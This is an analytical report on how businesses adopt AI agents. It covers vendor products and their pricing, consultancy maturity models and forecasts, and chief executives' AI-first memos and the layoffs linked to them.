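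SAP's autonomous enterprise also keeps people in charge, despite its name. *HFS Horizons* (2026) rated 12 vendors of agent technology and placed SAP in the second of three tiers, below Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. HFS Research collected the data between September 2025 and January 2026, before SAP announced its 200 agents.

ServiceNow's software routes requests within a company, such as from an employee with a broken laptop to the technician who can fix it. ServiceNow sells supervision as much as automation. Its AI Control Tower is a product for overseeing agents, and Hinchcliffe (2026), in *Agentic AI*, calls the company's approach "governance-first". Palantir, which sells data systems to governments and industry, is even more conservative. According to Hinchcliffe, it trades some of AI's flexibility for predictable steps that an auditor can check, because its customers cannot tolerate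 mistakes. By Anthropic's definitions, this approach is closer to a workflow than an agent.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a bicycle shop customer opens a web chat at eleven on a Sunday night. The helmet she ordered for her son is too small, and she needs a larger one by Friday.

The agent first needs the shop's records. The software identifies the customer from her login and gives the language model her order, her address and any earlier complaints. It can also supply documents such as the returns policy. In Salesforce's Agentforce, the part that does this is called Data 360. Without this information, the model could offer only general advice about helmets.

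The agent also needs instructions, which someone at the shop has written in ordinary English. They cover its tasks (exchanges and delivery questions), the policies that apply and what it must leave alone. The shop may not want its most important rules to depend on how the model interprets these instructions, so Salesforce lets developers fix some of the logic in a language called Agent Script. The shop might use it to require an identity check before any change of address, whatever the customer says.

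The model finds that the policy allows an exchange, checks the stock system for the next size up and finds one in the warehouse. It then creates the exchange in the order system, gets a return label from the courier's software and sends the customer a confirmation. The existing programs carry out these steps only if the agent has permission. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive quoted by Wheatley, says a company's existing permissions and controls still apply when people work through an outside tool such as ChatGPT.

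Suppose the customer mentions that her son fell while wearing the old helmet and that it cracked. The shop has told the agent to hand the conversation to an employee whenever a customer reports an injury. The agent stops, puts the conversation and the order record in an employee's queue, and tells the customer when to expect a reply. The shop might also require a handoff when a customer asks for a human or when a refund exceeds a certain amount. These settings determine whether the shop's staff are in the loop or above it.

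### What vendors charge

Vendors charge for agents by the user, the conversation, the action or the result. Salesforce tried the first three within 18 months, according to *Salesforce AI Ecosystem* (2026). It started at $2 per conversation, switched to $0.10 per action, and then offered subscriptions at $125 to $550 per user per month. The table applies these prices to the simple helmet exchange, assuming it takes six actions, and adds an invented price of $1 per result.

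| Pricing | Cost of the exchange | What brings the vendor more money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per user | Nothing beyond the monthly fee | More employees with subscriptions, or dearer subscriptions |
| Per conversation | $2 | More conversations that begin with the agent, even if a person has to finish them |
| Per action | $0.60 | More delegated work, and more steps in each job |
| Per result | $1, or nothing if a person takes over | More cases closed without a person |

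A vendor that charges per user has a reason to want its customers to keep their staff. Suppose a company pays $125 a month for each of 100 support workers. If agents let it halve the team, the vendor loses $6,250 a month. If the vendor also charges $0.10 for each action an agent takes, a case that takes ten actions brings in $1. The vendor then recovers the loss at 6,250 such cases a month, and earns more than it did before the cuts if agents handle more.

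Usage pricing has its own flaw, because a vendor earns twice as much when its agent takes 12 steps to do a six-step job. Pricing by tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, has the same flaw. Hinchcliffe reports that ServiceNow is moving to token pricing, and expects others to follow. In SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (2026), Dave Vellante and George Gilbert make the general point that more consumption "does not automatically generate more customer value".

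Paying per result gives the vendor a reason to define a result generously and to make human staff hard to reach, even though it seems the fairest arrangement for the customer. Salesforce says its agents "deflected" 90 percent of cases at the bookkeeping firm 1-800Accountant during tax week. HFS Research says they resolved 70 percent of the firm's customer chats in the peak tax season. The figures may cover different periods, but a deflected case is also different from a resolved one. It is a case that doesn't reach an employee, which can include a customer who gave up. A contract that pays per result would have to specify whether deflected cases count or only resolved ones.

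HFS Research expects the industry to move from subscriptions to usage pricing. Salesforce's last change was in the opposite direction, and Benioff told analysts in December that the seats customers buy for their employees were "durable". Salesforce has an interest in that being true, since those seats still bring in far more revenue than agents do.

### The case for buying agents

Agents are most obviously useful when staff are not at work. The recruitment company Adecco told Salesforce that 51 percent of its agents' conversations with job candidates took place outside standard hours. A business that uses human staff to answer messages overnight has to pay for the whole shift, however few people write in. With an agent charged by use, it pays only for the conversations that take place.

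An agent also changes how costs rise as a business grows. If a clerk costs the bicycle shop $30 an hour and handles six exchanges an hour, each exchange costs $5. At Christmas the shop has to recruit and train more clerks, and in January it has to let them go. The agent's bill also rises at Christmas, but by $0.60 an exchange, and it falls again when there are fewer exchanges. The shop still has to pay for setting up the agent, checking its work and handling the cases it passes to staff, so a business with few customers might save nothing.

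The vendors' best argument for buying from them rather than from someone else is that they already hold the customer's data. Any good model could write a polite reply about a helmet, but to exchange it, the model needs access to order and stock records, and somebody has to decide what it may change. A company that has used Salesforce or SAP for ten years made most of those decisions long ago.

*Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) reports that Benioff used this argument in August against investors who feared AI would make business software unnecessary. He said that agents' use of Salesforce's applications through two common kinds of connection had risen sixfold and that the most advanced models "depend on" such software.

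That is a good argument for keeping records in Salesforce, but a weaker one for buying its agents, since a customer can now connect Claude or ChatGPT instead. Vellante and Gilbert warn that customers may make their next purchase from another vendor. But they also cite a survey by the research firm Qualitate, in which 75 percent of customers who had worked out or experienced the cost of using Salesforce's software through outside agents expected to spend more with the company.

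### Old products under new names

Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, uses the term "agent washing" for when vendors sell an existing chatbot, assistant or robotic process automation program as an agent without adding much ability to act by itself. It estimated that of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents, only about 130 actually did. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks.

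Gartner partly blamed the models of the time, which it thought were too immature for complex business goals. Models have improved greatly since June 2025, but the relabelling has continued. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) found it in supply chain planning software, where most "agentic" features interpreted questions or made recommendations but left decision-making largely unchanged. It advised customers not to believe any vendor that promised fully autonomous planning before 2027. Microsoft's report used a supply chain to illustrate its third phase, but the real supply chain agent it describes, at the chemicals company Dow, flags misapplied fees.

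Salesforce added the word "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products in October 2025, according to *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* (Dina, 2026). Sales Cloud, its main product for sales teams, became Agentforce Sales. Less than a year later, Salesforce removed the word from some of its biggest products, and Sales Cloud got its old name back. In the meantime, the company had divided its reported revenue into two categories, one of them called "Agentforce Apps" (Salesforce, 2026). The renamed products did contain agents, so this was not quite agent washing in Gartner's sense, but it made ordinary software subscriptions look like agent revenue.

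Investors could still check how much revenue Agentforce brought in, because Salesforce published it separately. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue passed $1.5 billion in the quarter that ended in July, about 3 percent of the company's total revenue at its current rate. On 2 December Salesforce replaced this figure with a count of tasks, which had risen from 4 billion to 7.2 billion in a quarter. The count covers AI features as well as agents, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), and Salesforce had recalculated the earlier number. Agentforce's revenue was still growing fast when Salesforce stopped reporting it, so the company probably wasn't hiding a fall. But the count doesn't show how much the tasks are worth to customers, whereas revenue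 at least shows what customers will pay.

Adoption has been slower than the vendors imply. In October 2025, Salesforce said that Agentforce "isn't another AI pilot". At the time, 12,000 of Salesforce's 150,000 customers were Agentforce customers, according to ITPro's *‘I don't think anyone is farther in the enterprise’*. Eleven months later, Qualitate found that most of the organisations it interviewed were still running pilots or proofs of concept.

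The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed firms that install Salesforce's products. Only a third saw strong interest in Agentforce, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*. Another 56 percent expected interest to come but thought projects needed time. None of the firms considered Agentforce a driver of bookings, according to CBINEWS's *客户对Agentforce的兴趣增长，但转化为实质收入面临挑战* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the survey. Customers and installers told another bank, KeyBanc, that companies' data was too inconsistent for agents and that the product was not good enough yet.

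Benioff responds to such criticism by pointing to growth. He told ITPro that Agentforce was the fastest-growing product in Salesforce's history, and in December he described an "incredible acceleration" in customers' use of AI. Both claims could be true even if most customers are only trying the product out. Salesforce has also paid $3.6 billion for Fin, a customer service startup, and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which also automates customer service. These deals may mean that Salesforce shares KeyBanc's doubts about Agentforce, or just that it wants a larger share of a growing market.

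Microsoft attributes the difficulty to its customers. In its 2026 survey, culture, management and other features of the organisation accounted for 67 percent of the benefit workers reported from AI, and workers' own attitudes and habits accounted for 32 percent. HFS Research likewise thinks the technology is ready but companies' data and ways of working are not. KeyBanc's findings on data partly support this. But Microsoft asked the same people to rate both their employer and the benefits of AI, and workers who like their managers may rate both highly. Microsoft also did not compare good agents with bad ones, so its survey cannot rule out problems with the product.

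## Consultancies' maturity models and forecasts

Microsoft's three phases are a simple maturity model, a series of stages that a vendor or consultancy says companies go through as they adopt a technology. Consultancies publish more elaborate models and sell companies help in moving through the stages.

Gartner describes its AI maturity model as a tool for diagnosis and planning. A company fills in a questionnaire about seven areas: strategy, data, governance, engineering, operating model, culture and the value it gets from AI products. Its answers place it in one of five stages, from "Foundational", where people experiment without much coordination, to "Transformational", where AI changes how the company makes decisions and competes. The company then chooses a target for each area and looks for the largest gaps.

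The questionnaire can be useful. A retailer might learn that its engineers are ready for agents but that its stock records are too unreliable for an agent to promise delivery dates. The questionnaire also brings Gartner business. Visitors to its website give their contact details to start a demonstration. Hardly any companies start at the top level, so almost all will find gaps, and the report for paying clients recommends Gartner's own resources for closing each one.

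### McKinsey's agentic organization

McKinsey published *The agentic organization* on 26 September 2025. Most of the article is about what a company should become, which McKinsey divides into five "pillars":

- **Business model:** companies reach customers through AI assistants and collect private data that rivals cannot get.
- **Operating model:** small teams that own a result, such as launching a product, replace separate departments.
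- **Governance:** software checks the agents' work continuously, while people keep final accountability.
- **Workforce, people and culture:** employees set goals and deal with the cases that agents get wrong.
- **Technology and data:** staff outside the IT department build their own software with agents' help.

McKinsey illustrates this with a bank customer who wants to buy a house. A personal AI "concierge" sets several other agents to work. One suggests properties, another tailors a mortgage offer to the customer's finances, and others check the deal against the bank's policies, finalise the contract and pay out the loan. A team of supervisors, mortgage experts and frontline employees oversees all of it.

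McKinsey expects such processes to bring the cost of serving one more customer down towards the cost of computing, but it does not specify whether anyone has to approve the loan. If an underwriter who costs $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each application, every mortgage costs at least $20 in labour, however cheap computing becomes. The bank can avoid that cost only by moving the underwriter above the loop to review only exceptions. Its losses then depend on how well the agents recognise an exception.

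McKinsey, citing its own experience, says that a team of two to five people can "already" supervise 50 to 100 agents, or 10 to 50 agents per person. It doesn't name a company, or report how many cases such a team handles, how often people step in or how many mistakes reach customers. The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much work is automated. If one agent reads an invoice and matches it to an order, a designer could split the job between two agents and double the ratio without automating anything more.

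McKinsey proposes several kinds of control agent. In the bank, a critic agent might question a property valuation, a guardrail agent might block a loan above a set limit, and a compliance agent might watch for changes in the law. McKinsey concedes that human oversight still limits how many agents a company can use. Control agents raise that limit only if people can rely on them without checking most of their decisions too.

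The evidence comes from McKinsey's work with unnamed companies it calls pioneers. One bank used ten squads of agents to check customers' identities and improved the quality and consistency of the results. Another cut the time and effort of modernising its old computer systems by "up to 50 percent", which is the best result. McKinsey warns in general terms about pilots that never affect profits, but describes no client whose agents failed.

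### Who is accountable

A later McKinsey post, *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, divides work with agents into three types. In a human-led workflow, agents assist people. At a drinks company, for example, agents analysed customers' online comments, and product managers decided what to develop. In an agent-led workflow with humans in the loop, agents do more but leave critical decisions to people. A homebuilder's agents took over administrative work from its sales representatives, who still negotiated the contracts. In a fully agentic workflow, agents operate independently. A grocery retailer's agents recommend products to shoppers, while employees monitor the results and adjust the system for seasons and promotions.

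Human-led work has two lines of accountability. A marketing manager who sends an AI-written email campaign answers for the campaign, and whoever built and tuned the agents answers for their accuracy and guardrails. McKinsey expects the two to merge in the other types of workflow. Merging them makes it clear whom to blame but removes an independent check where agents have the most freedom. The person who tunes an agent also judges when it is ready to move from "intern" to "supervisor", and McKinsey suggests no test, such as a maximum error rate, for that promotion.

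The grocery example is weak support for the most autonomous type. Bohnsack and de Wet use Amazon's product recommendations to illustrate a much lower stage, in which AI improves a business that people still run. A bad recommendation also does little harm, since the shopper can ignore it, while a bank that lets agents approve mortgages takes a much larger risk.

### Other ladders

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,250 senior executives and AI decision-makers for *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), which scores their companies on 41 dimensions and sorts them into four groups. Five percent were in the highest group, "future-built", and another 35 percent were "scalers". BCG called the 60 percent in the other two groups "laggards", and these companies reported minimal gains from AI.

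Deloitte describes agents in 2025 as making "rule-bound choices", mostly with a person in the loop. By 2028, it expects agents to act much more on their own, while people review their work and other agents monitor them. Gartner (2025) has a second maturity model, which gives a date for each stage in the development of business software.

| Ladder | Stages, lowest first | What it ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
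| Gartner, AI maturity | Foundational; emerging; operational; scaled; transformational | A company's ability to use AI |
| Gartner, business software | Assistants (2025); agents for single tasks (2026); agents that collaborate within an application (2027); agents that work across applications (2028); office workers who create or govern agents (2029) | What software can do, and how people use it |
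| BCG | Stagnating; emerging; scaling; future-built | A company's ability to use AI and the value it gets |
| Deloitte | Human in the loop (2025); human as reviewer, with monitoring agents (2028) | Agents' autonomy |
| McKinsey, workflows | Human-led; agent-led with humans in the loop; fully agentic | Agents' autonomy in one workflow |
| Bohnsack and de Wet | Established; AI-augmented; human-in-the-loop; autonomous | Who runs the business, people or AI |

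A company can score high on BCG's or Gartner's maturity model without being autonomous. For example, a bank could use AI in every department and profit from it while a person still approves every loan.

Bohnsack and de Wet are the most explicit about handing decisions over to AI. At their lowest stage, people decide and do nearly everything. AI then begins to support decisions in some departments. At the next stage, AI leads operations, while people set objectives and intervene selectively. In an autonomous business, AI senses, decides and adapts across the whole company, and people rarely intervene.

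They imagine Ryanair, the low-cost airline, making this climb. Algorithms already adjust its ticket prices, but managers decide where to expand and how to respond to a price war. In the thought experiment, an "AI Factory" uses data on bookings, rivals' prices, aircraft and customers' behaviour to set fares, assign aircraft to flights and schedule maintenance, while managers write the rules it must follow.

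The example makes the stages easier to picture, but it doesn't show that Ryanair would benefit from reaching the top one. Bohnsack and de Wet don't estimate the savings or work through a failure. The example also suggests that a company can be at several stages at once, since Ryanair's fares already change without a manager approving each one. The airline might sensibly automate pricing fully but keep people involved in maintenance decisions, because a badly scheduled repair could endanger passengers, while a bad fare loses some revenue.

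Bohnsack and de Wet expect more autonomy mainly because of what they call "synthetic competition", in which companies run by AI respond to one another at machine speed. If a rival's software can match a fare cut within seconds, an airline whose managers approve each fare will be too slow. But they also point out that an advantage is harder to keep when every company can respond instantly. In that case, passengers might gain more from the automation than the airlines.

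They are less clear about how much control people would keep. A footnote says that people "never cede control", but the diagram of the path to autonomy labels that path a "reduction of strategic control". Both could be true if owners kept the right to overrule the software but seldom used it.

### What moves a company up or down

Of these frameworks, only BCG's and Gartner's maturity model sort actual companies into stages, and both rely on what people at those companies report. Gartner (2025) asked 432 people in six countries seven questions and rated each area from 1 to 5. High-maturity companies averaged 4.2 to 4.5, and low-maturity ones 1.6 to 2.2. Among leaders at high-maturity companies, 45 percent said their AI projects stayed in use for at least three years, compared with 20 percent at low-maturity ones. The gap may partly reflect an early start, because Gartner ran the survey in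 late 2024, when a company that had begun using AI in 2023 could not yet have kept a project going for three years.

BCG's maturity model is partly circular. It describes "future-built" companies as ones that consistently get substantial value from AI, so they should be expected to get more value than the others. BCG also looks at shareholder returns for the three years to May 2025, which don't depend on executives' opinions. But AI may not explain higher returns, because successful companies already have more money to spend on it.

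Companies that Gartner (2026) calls high performers, which track the returns on their AI projects and drop the weak ones, reported positive returns on 81 percent of their projects. TechInformed, a trade publication, notes that Gartner's public release does not define a positive return or establish that the companies' management practices caused those returns. Dropping weak projects may also raise the percentage by removing failures from the count.

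Surveys at least include companies that are doing badly, unlike McKinsey's selection of clients. But the most useful evidence for giving an agent more freedom is how often it makes serious mistakes, and neither the surveys nor the client stories provide that. The bank could have its mortgage agent recommend a decision on several thousand applications while underwriters continued to decide them. If the agent's recommendations proved at least as good as the underwriters' decisions, the bank could let it approve small loans alone, and withdraw that permission if defaults rose.

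None of the maturity models includes a step back toward more human involvement. McKinsey's comes closest, since compliance officers in it can "adjust the level of human involvement", presumably up or down. Bohnsack and de Wet leave the conditions for bringing people back to future research, but suggest, for example, that an AI sales agent might hire people if selling to other companies' AI buyers stopped working well.

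Gartner itself expects many companies to reverse some of their automation. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30 percent of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they overhaul their workforce planning. It also expects 70 percent of companies to abandon agent systems built for them by a vendor's own engineers by 2028, as the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* (2026) reported, mainly because of rising costs and customers' inability to develop the systems further once the contract ends. Maturity models that describe only increasing autonomy do not help such companies work out which decisions to take back first or who still knows how to make them.

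### Is the top stage inevitable?

Gartner analyst Don Scheibenreif calls autonomous business an "inevitable future" in a company announcement (Gartner, 2026). The announcement relies on a survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders. In 2025, 54 percent said their automation was limited to specific tasks. Only 13 percent expected that still to be true at the end of 2028, while 27 percent expected their organisations to operate "primarily without human intervention" by then.

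Gartner (2026) reported that 80 percent of the executives also expected autonomous business to be the dominant form of business by 2030. The later date may explain part of the gap between 80 and 27 percent. Gartner also defines autonomous business broadly, as a strategy in which software agents and "machine customers" make decisions and take action. A company could pursue such a strategy while keeping people in most of its processes.

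The executives decide what their companies buy, so their expectations are some evidence of what companies will buy, but they are weaker evidence of how well agents will work. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* describes fully autonomous agents as not ready for most business uses. In Gartner (2026), the analyst Helen Poitevin predicts that autonomous business will create more work for people in the long term. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 percent of leaders expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous under human oversight within four years, but 75 percent agree that people and agents create more value together than agents do alone.

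McKinsey expects agents to make companies faster and cheaper to run, and urges companies to move "as quickly as possible" or risk falling behind competitors. Its own figures give some reason to doubt the urgency. It estimates that 89 percent of organisations still work as they did in the industrial age, and only 9 percent have adopted the operating models of the digital age. Most organisations have therefore survived for decades without making the previous change that consultants recommended. The figures don't prove that waiting is safe, because they exclude companies that waited and went out of business, but they do suggest that many companies can wait for better evidence.

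### How the forecasts have fared

Gartner's best-known forecast is that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. Gartner's Japanese branch repeated the forecast at a conference in August 2026, according to *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) on the trade site DIGITAL X.

The results so far are compatible with the forecast but don't settle it. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. That is a share of firms rather than projects, so a firm that cancelled one project out of 20 would count. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of computer infrastructure, who reported that 28 percent of their uses of AI fully succeeded and 20 percent failed outright. The other 52 percent fell somewhere in between,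 and the forecast could come true if companies gave up on many of them. Disappointment is common. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity and*, reports that only 3 percent of organisations have met their productivity and savings goals.

Gartner's forecasts for software are hard to reconcile. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33 percent of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later it predicted that 40 percent would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. It may have defined the two categories differently, but a reader would reasonably take the second forecast as a large revision of the first. Gartner also sometimes states the newer figure as "up to 40%", which almost any result would satisfy. Vendors such as SAP and Salesforce have since put agents into many of their products. But an application can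 include an agent that no customer has switched on, so the newer forecast could come true well before most companies use agents.

Companies have been slower than software makers. In mid-2025, 75 percent of the technology managers Gartner (2025) surveyed were piloting, deploying or using some form of agent, but only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives found that 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Deloitte's *Tech trends 2026* puts the share with agents in regular use at 11 percent. The 17 and 11 percent figures are much lower than the 57 percent that Anthropic reported for multi-stage work, probably because the surveys asked different people and counted different things as deployment. Models have improved quickly since the surveys, so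 the current figures are probably higher.

Gartner's spending forecasts have risen sharply. In August 2025, its best case had agentic AI generating more than $450 billion a year in business application revenue by 2035. By May 2026, it was forecasting that spending on agent software would reach $376.3 billion in 2027, which is more than four-fifths of the 2035 figure, eight years sooner. The two forecasts may cover different products, and much of the growth could come from vendors counting existing software as agents, as Salesforce did for a time when it renamed its products.

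Gartner's forecast about decisions made by agents is the most relevant to the autonomous enterprise and the hardest to check. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024, but it did not explain what counts as one decision. If an agent approves a refund after checking the order, the policy and a photograph, it might have made one decision or four. Without a rule for counting, nobody can tell whether the share in late 2026 is 2 percent or 10 percent. Deloitte's *Unleashing agentic AI’s true potential* still cites the figure near the start of its case for redesigning companies around agents, but adds no independent estimate.

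## Chief executives' AI-first memos and the language of helping or replacing staff

Since 2025, several chief executives have sent staff memos ordering their companies to redesign work around AI, a change that vendors and consultancies can only recommend. This policy, usually called AI-first, means designing work for AI and adding people only where AI falls short.

### Shopify's memo

Tobi Lütke sent the best-known of these memos to Shopify's staff in late March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He posted it on X on 7 April because someone was leaking it. He told the company's more than 8,000 employees that:

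- everyone must learn to use AI well, since he doubted that anyone could opt out
- work with AI should dominate the prototype stage of every project
- performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use
- employees should teach themselves, and share their failures as well as their successes
- before asking for more staff or resources, teams "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI"
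- the rules applied to him and the other executives too

Most of the Shopify memo is about helping employees do more. Lütke called AI a "multiplier" and wrote that some colleagues had used it to get a hundred times as much done, though he gave no measurements. Goldman (2025) reported in *Shopify is saying the quiet part out loud* that the memo went viral because of its sentence about asking for more staff.

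### How a hiring gate works

That sentence sets up a hiring gate, which requires a team to show that AI cannot do a job before hiring a person. Suppose a team of ten answers merchants' questions about tax, and its manager wants an eleventh member. As well as showing that the queue of questions is growing, the manager must show that AI could not clear it. The obvious way is to give an agent a few weeks of real questions, count the wrong answers and time the corrections. If checking and correcting the agent's answers takes longer than answering the questions, the manager has a case for hiring.

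The hiring rule shifts the burden of proof from people who want to automate a job to people who want to hire, who must now show that the software can't do the work. If nobody is sure, the company doesn't hire. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* objects that teams can't prove a negative. A manager can show that an agent failed a particular test, but not that it would fail with better instructions or next month's model. Lütke wrote that many people give up after one disappointing prompt, so a sceptical superior can always blame the team. He didn't specify what error rate or length of trial would be enough to justify a hire.

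There is still a good case for requiring managers to try AI before they hire. Managers often gain status from larger teams, and they may not bother with an unfamiliar tool if hiring is easier. If the trial fails, the company loses a few weeks, but it could pay an unnecessary employee's salary for years.

But the gate also gives managers reasons to misreport the results. A manager who badly needs another person benefits from a half-hearted trial of AI. Others may want to impress, and can report that AI does the work while their team corrects its mistakes unpaid. Senior executives are less likely to notice the second problem, because overwork doesn't show up in headcount. Reviewing employees on their use of AI makes this worse, since a manager who reports that AI failed may appear to have used it badly.

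Amazon has tried to deal with this. In a memo to its software engineers, the executive Terk Terkowitz wrote that if their work does not benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing". He asked them to document why and tell their managers. But he also recommended watching the tenth of staff who use AI least, as Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*. An engineer who honestly reports that AI doesn't help may end up in that group.

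A rule that hiring must be justified can shrink a company more if it also covers replacements for people who leave. Bohnsack and de Wet read Shopify's rule as applying to any new hire, although Lütke wrote of "more headcount", which suggests it covers only additional posts. If a company of 8,000 loses 10 percent of its staff a year and has to justify every replacement, it could shrink by up to 800 people in that time without laying anyone off.

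### Duolingo, Fiverr and Amazon

Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced a similar rule in April 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces his list of "constructive constraints", under which a team gets more staff only if it "cannot automate more of their work". Read literally, this is stricter than Shopify's requirement that a team show AI can't do the additional work, because almost any team could automate a little more of what it does. Von Ahn was willing to accept "occasional small hits on quality" to move quickly, according to BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI*.

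He also planned to gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, while assuring employees that the policy was not about "replacing Duos", as Tom's Guide's *Duolingo now plans to use AI instead of new hires or contractors* reported. After a backlash he said that he "did not give enough context" and that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee, according to Fortune (2025). The layoff claim is consistent with the memo, because the workers he planned to replace with AI were contractors, not full-time employees.

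Micha Kaufman runs Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace that has about 1,000 employees. In April 2025 he told staff that Fiverr should get more out of its existing resources before hiring more people, though he set no formal test. He also warned them that "AI is coming for your jobs" and for his own. He told Goldman that he was being candid because he cared about people and wanted to wake them up. His public message was more optimistic. CTech's *AI is coming for your job* describes a later post by Kaufman as a marked change of tone, and he appeared on a podcast episode subtitled "Empowering Creators, Not Replacing Them".

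Andy Jassy's email to Amazon's staff on 17 June 2025 forecast how AI would affect jobs but set no conditions for hiring. He wrote that AI agents would be "teammates" and would make jobs "even more exciting and fun". He also expected them to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within a few years, as the company would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. Amazon published the email. Jassy told the public much the same on the television channel CNBC two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025).

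### The memos of 2026

By 2026 some memos announced layoffs. On 26 February Jack Dorsey, the head of Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. He wrote that AI tools had changed "what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block, saying AI has changed the*). He told employees he would rather make the change on Block's own terms than be "forced into it reactively". He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year, according to Briefly's *Jack Dorsey shrinks Block to 'intelligencenative' model, cutting 4,000 jobs*.

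Block's shares rose more than 20 percent. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, denied that the cuts were "about bloat". Fortune (2026) calculated that gross profit per employee would double to about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of that increase would come from having fewer employees. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18 percent, to $12.2 billion, which would have been about $1.2 million per employee with its old staff of 10,000.

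Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reports doubts about whether AI was the real reason for the cuts. According to Newser, Dorsey told investors that the turning point came in December, when he realised how advanced the models had become. Two months was little time to establish that AI could do the work of 4,000 people, so the cuts were probably a bet that it soon would.

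Other chief executives did not seem to be following him. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that in March, 9 percent of chief executives at large US companies planned to cut staff that year because of AI, and 55 percent expected to hire more because of it. Hoffman (2026) cites another survey, in which the share expecting AI to cause significant job cuts fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026.

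Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut 14 percent of its staff in May 2026. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, partly blamed a slump in the crypto market. Fortune (2026) reported that he also abolished "pure managers", who supervise without doing the work themselves, and planned "AI-native pods". Like the one-person company, some pods would have a single person who directs agents and does the jobs of engineer, designer and product manager.

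Job van der Voort of Remote, which handles payroll and hiring for other companies, issued a milder directive in November. He told every employee to take a five-hour AI course or fall short in their performance review, according to *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI* (Royle, 2026).

### Augmentation and replacement

Executives describe AI's effect on staff as either augmentation, where AI raises what a worker can do, or replacement, where AI does a task the worker used to do. One tool can do both. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites reports that Devin, an AI agent that writes software, lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five. Devin augments that engineer, but whether it replaces the other four depends on how much software the company wants.

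Suppose five engineers together used to finish five projects a month, and with an AI tool each can finish five alone. If the company has only five projects a month worth doing, it needs one engineer. If it has 15, it needs three, so the tool has helped three engineers and replaced two. If it has 25, it needs all five.

Calling AI a "multiplier", as Lütke did, therefore doesn't settle whether jobs will go. Dario Amodei of Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. But for everyone to keep their job, customers would have to buy ten times as much. If they buy only three times as much, the company needs 30 percent of its staff. Amodei was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led people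 to burn more coal, because using it had become cheaper. Greater efficiency increases total use in some markets but not all.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia distinguishes a job from its tasks. A radiologist's task is to read scans, he says, but the job is patient care, and radiologists are in short supply despite old predictions that AI would make them unnecessary. That is good evidence against predicting that a job will disappear because one of its tasks is automated. But the number of jobs could still fall. If radiologists spent half their time reading scans and AI took over all of that work, a hospital with the same number of patients would need half as many radiologists.

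### What leaders have said, and to whom

Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collects statements that show a change of tone in 2026. The table adds others, including an email in which Andy Jassy spoke of AI both helping and replacing staff.

| Speaker | On replacing people | On helping them, or on smaller losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (2023) | "I'm delighted to be wrong about this" (May 2026) |
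| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years (May 2025) | "everyone does the 10% of the job" (May 2026) |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Technology "such that nobody has to program" (by 2025) | Scaring people away would mean "we're going to run out of software engineers" (2026) |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | "fundamentally labor-replacing tools" (2024) | "I said 'tasks'", which "does not mean jobs" (June 2026) |
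| Andy Jassy, Amazon | AI will "reduce our total corporate workforce" (June 2025) | "even more exciting and fun" jobs (same email) |

Altman's change was abrupt. In February 2026 he said AI would soon do a chief executive's job better than "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*). Three months later he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He had also tried letting AI answer his messages but went back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people, which is better evidence of his preferences than of AI's abilities.

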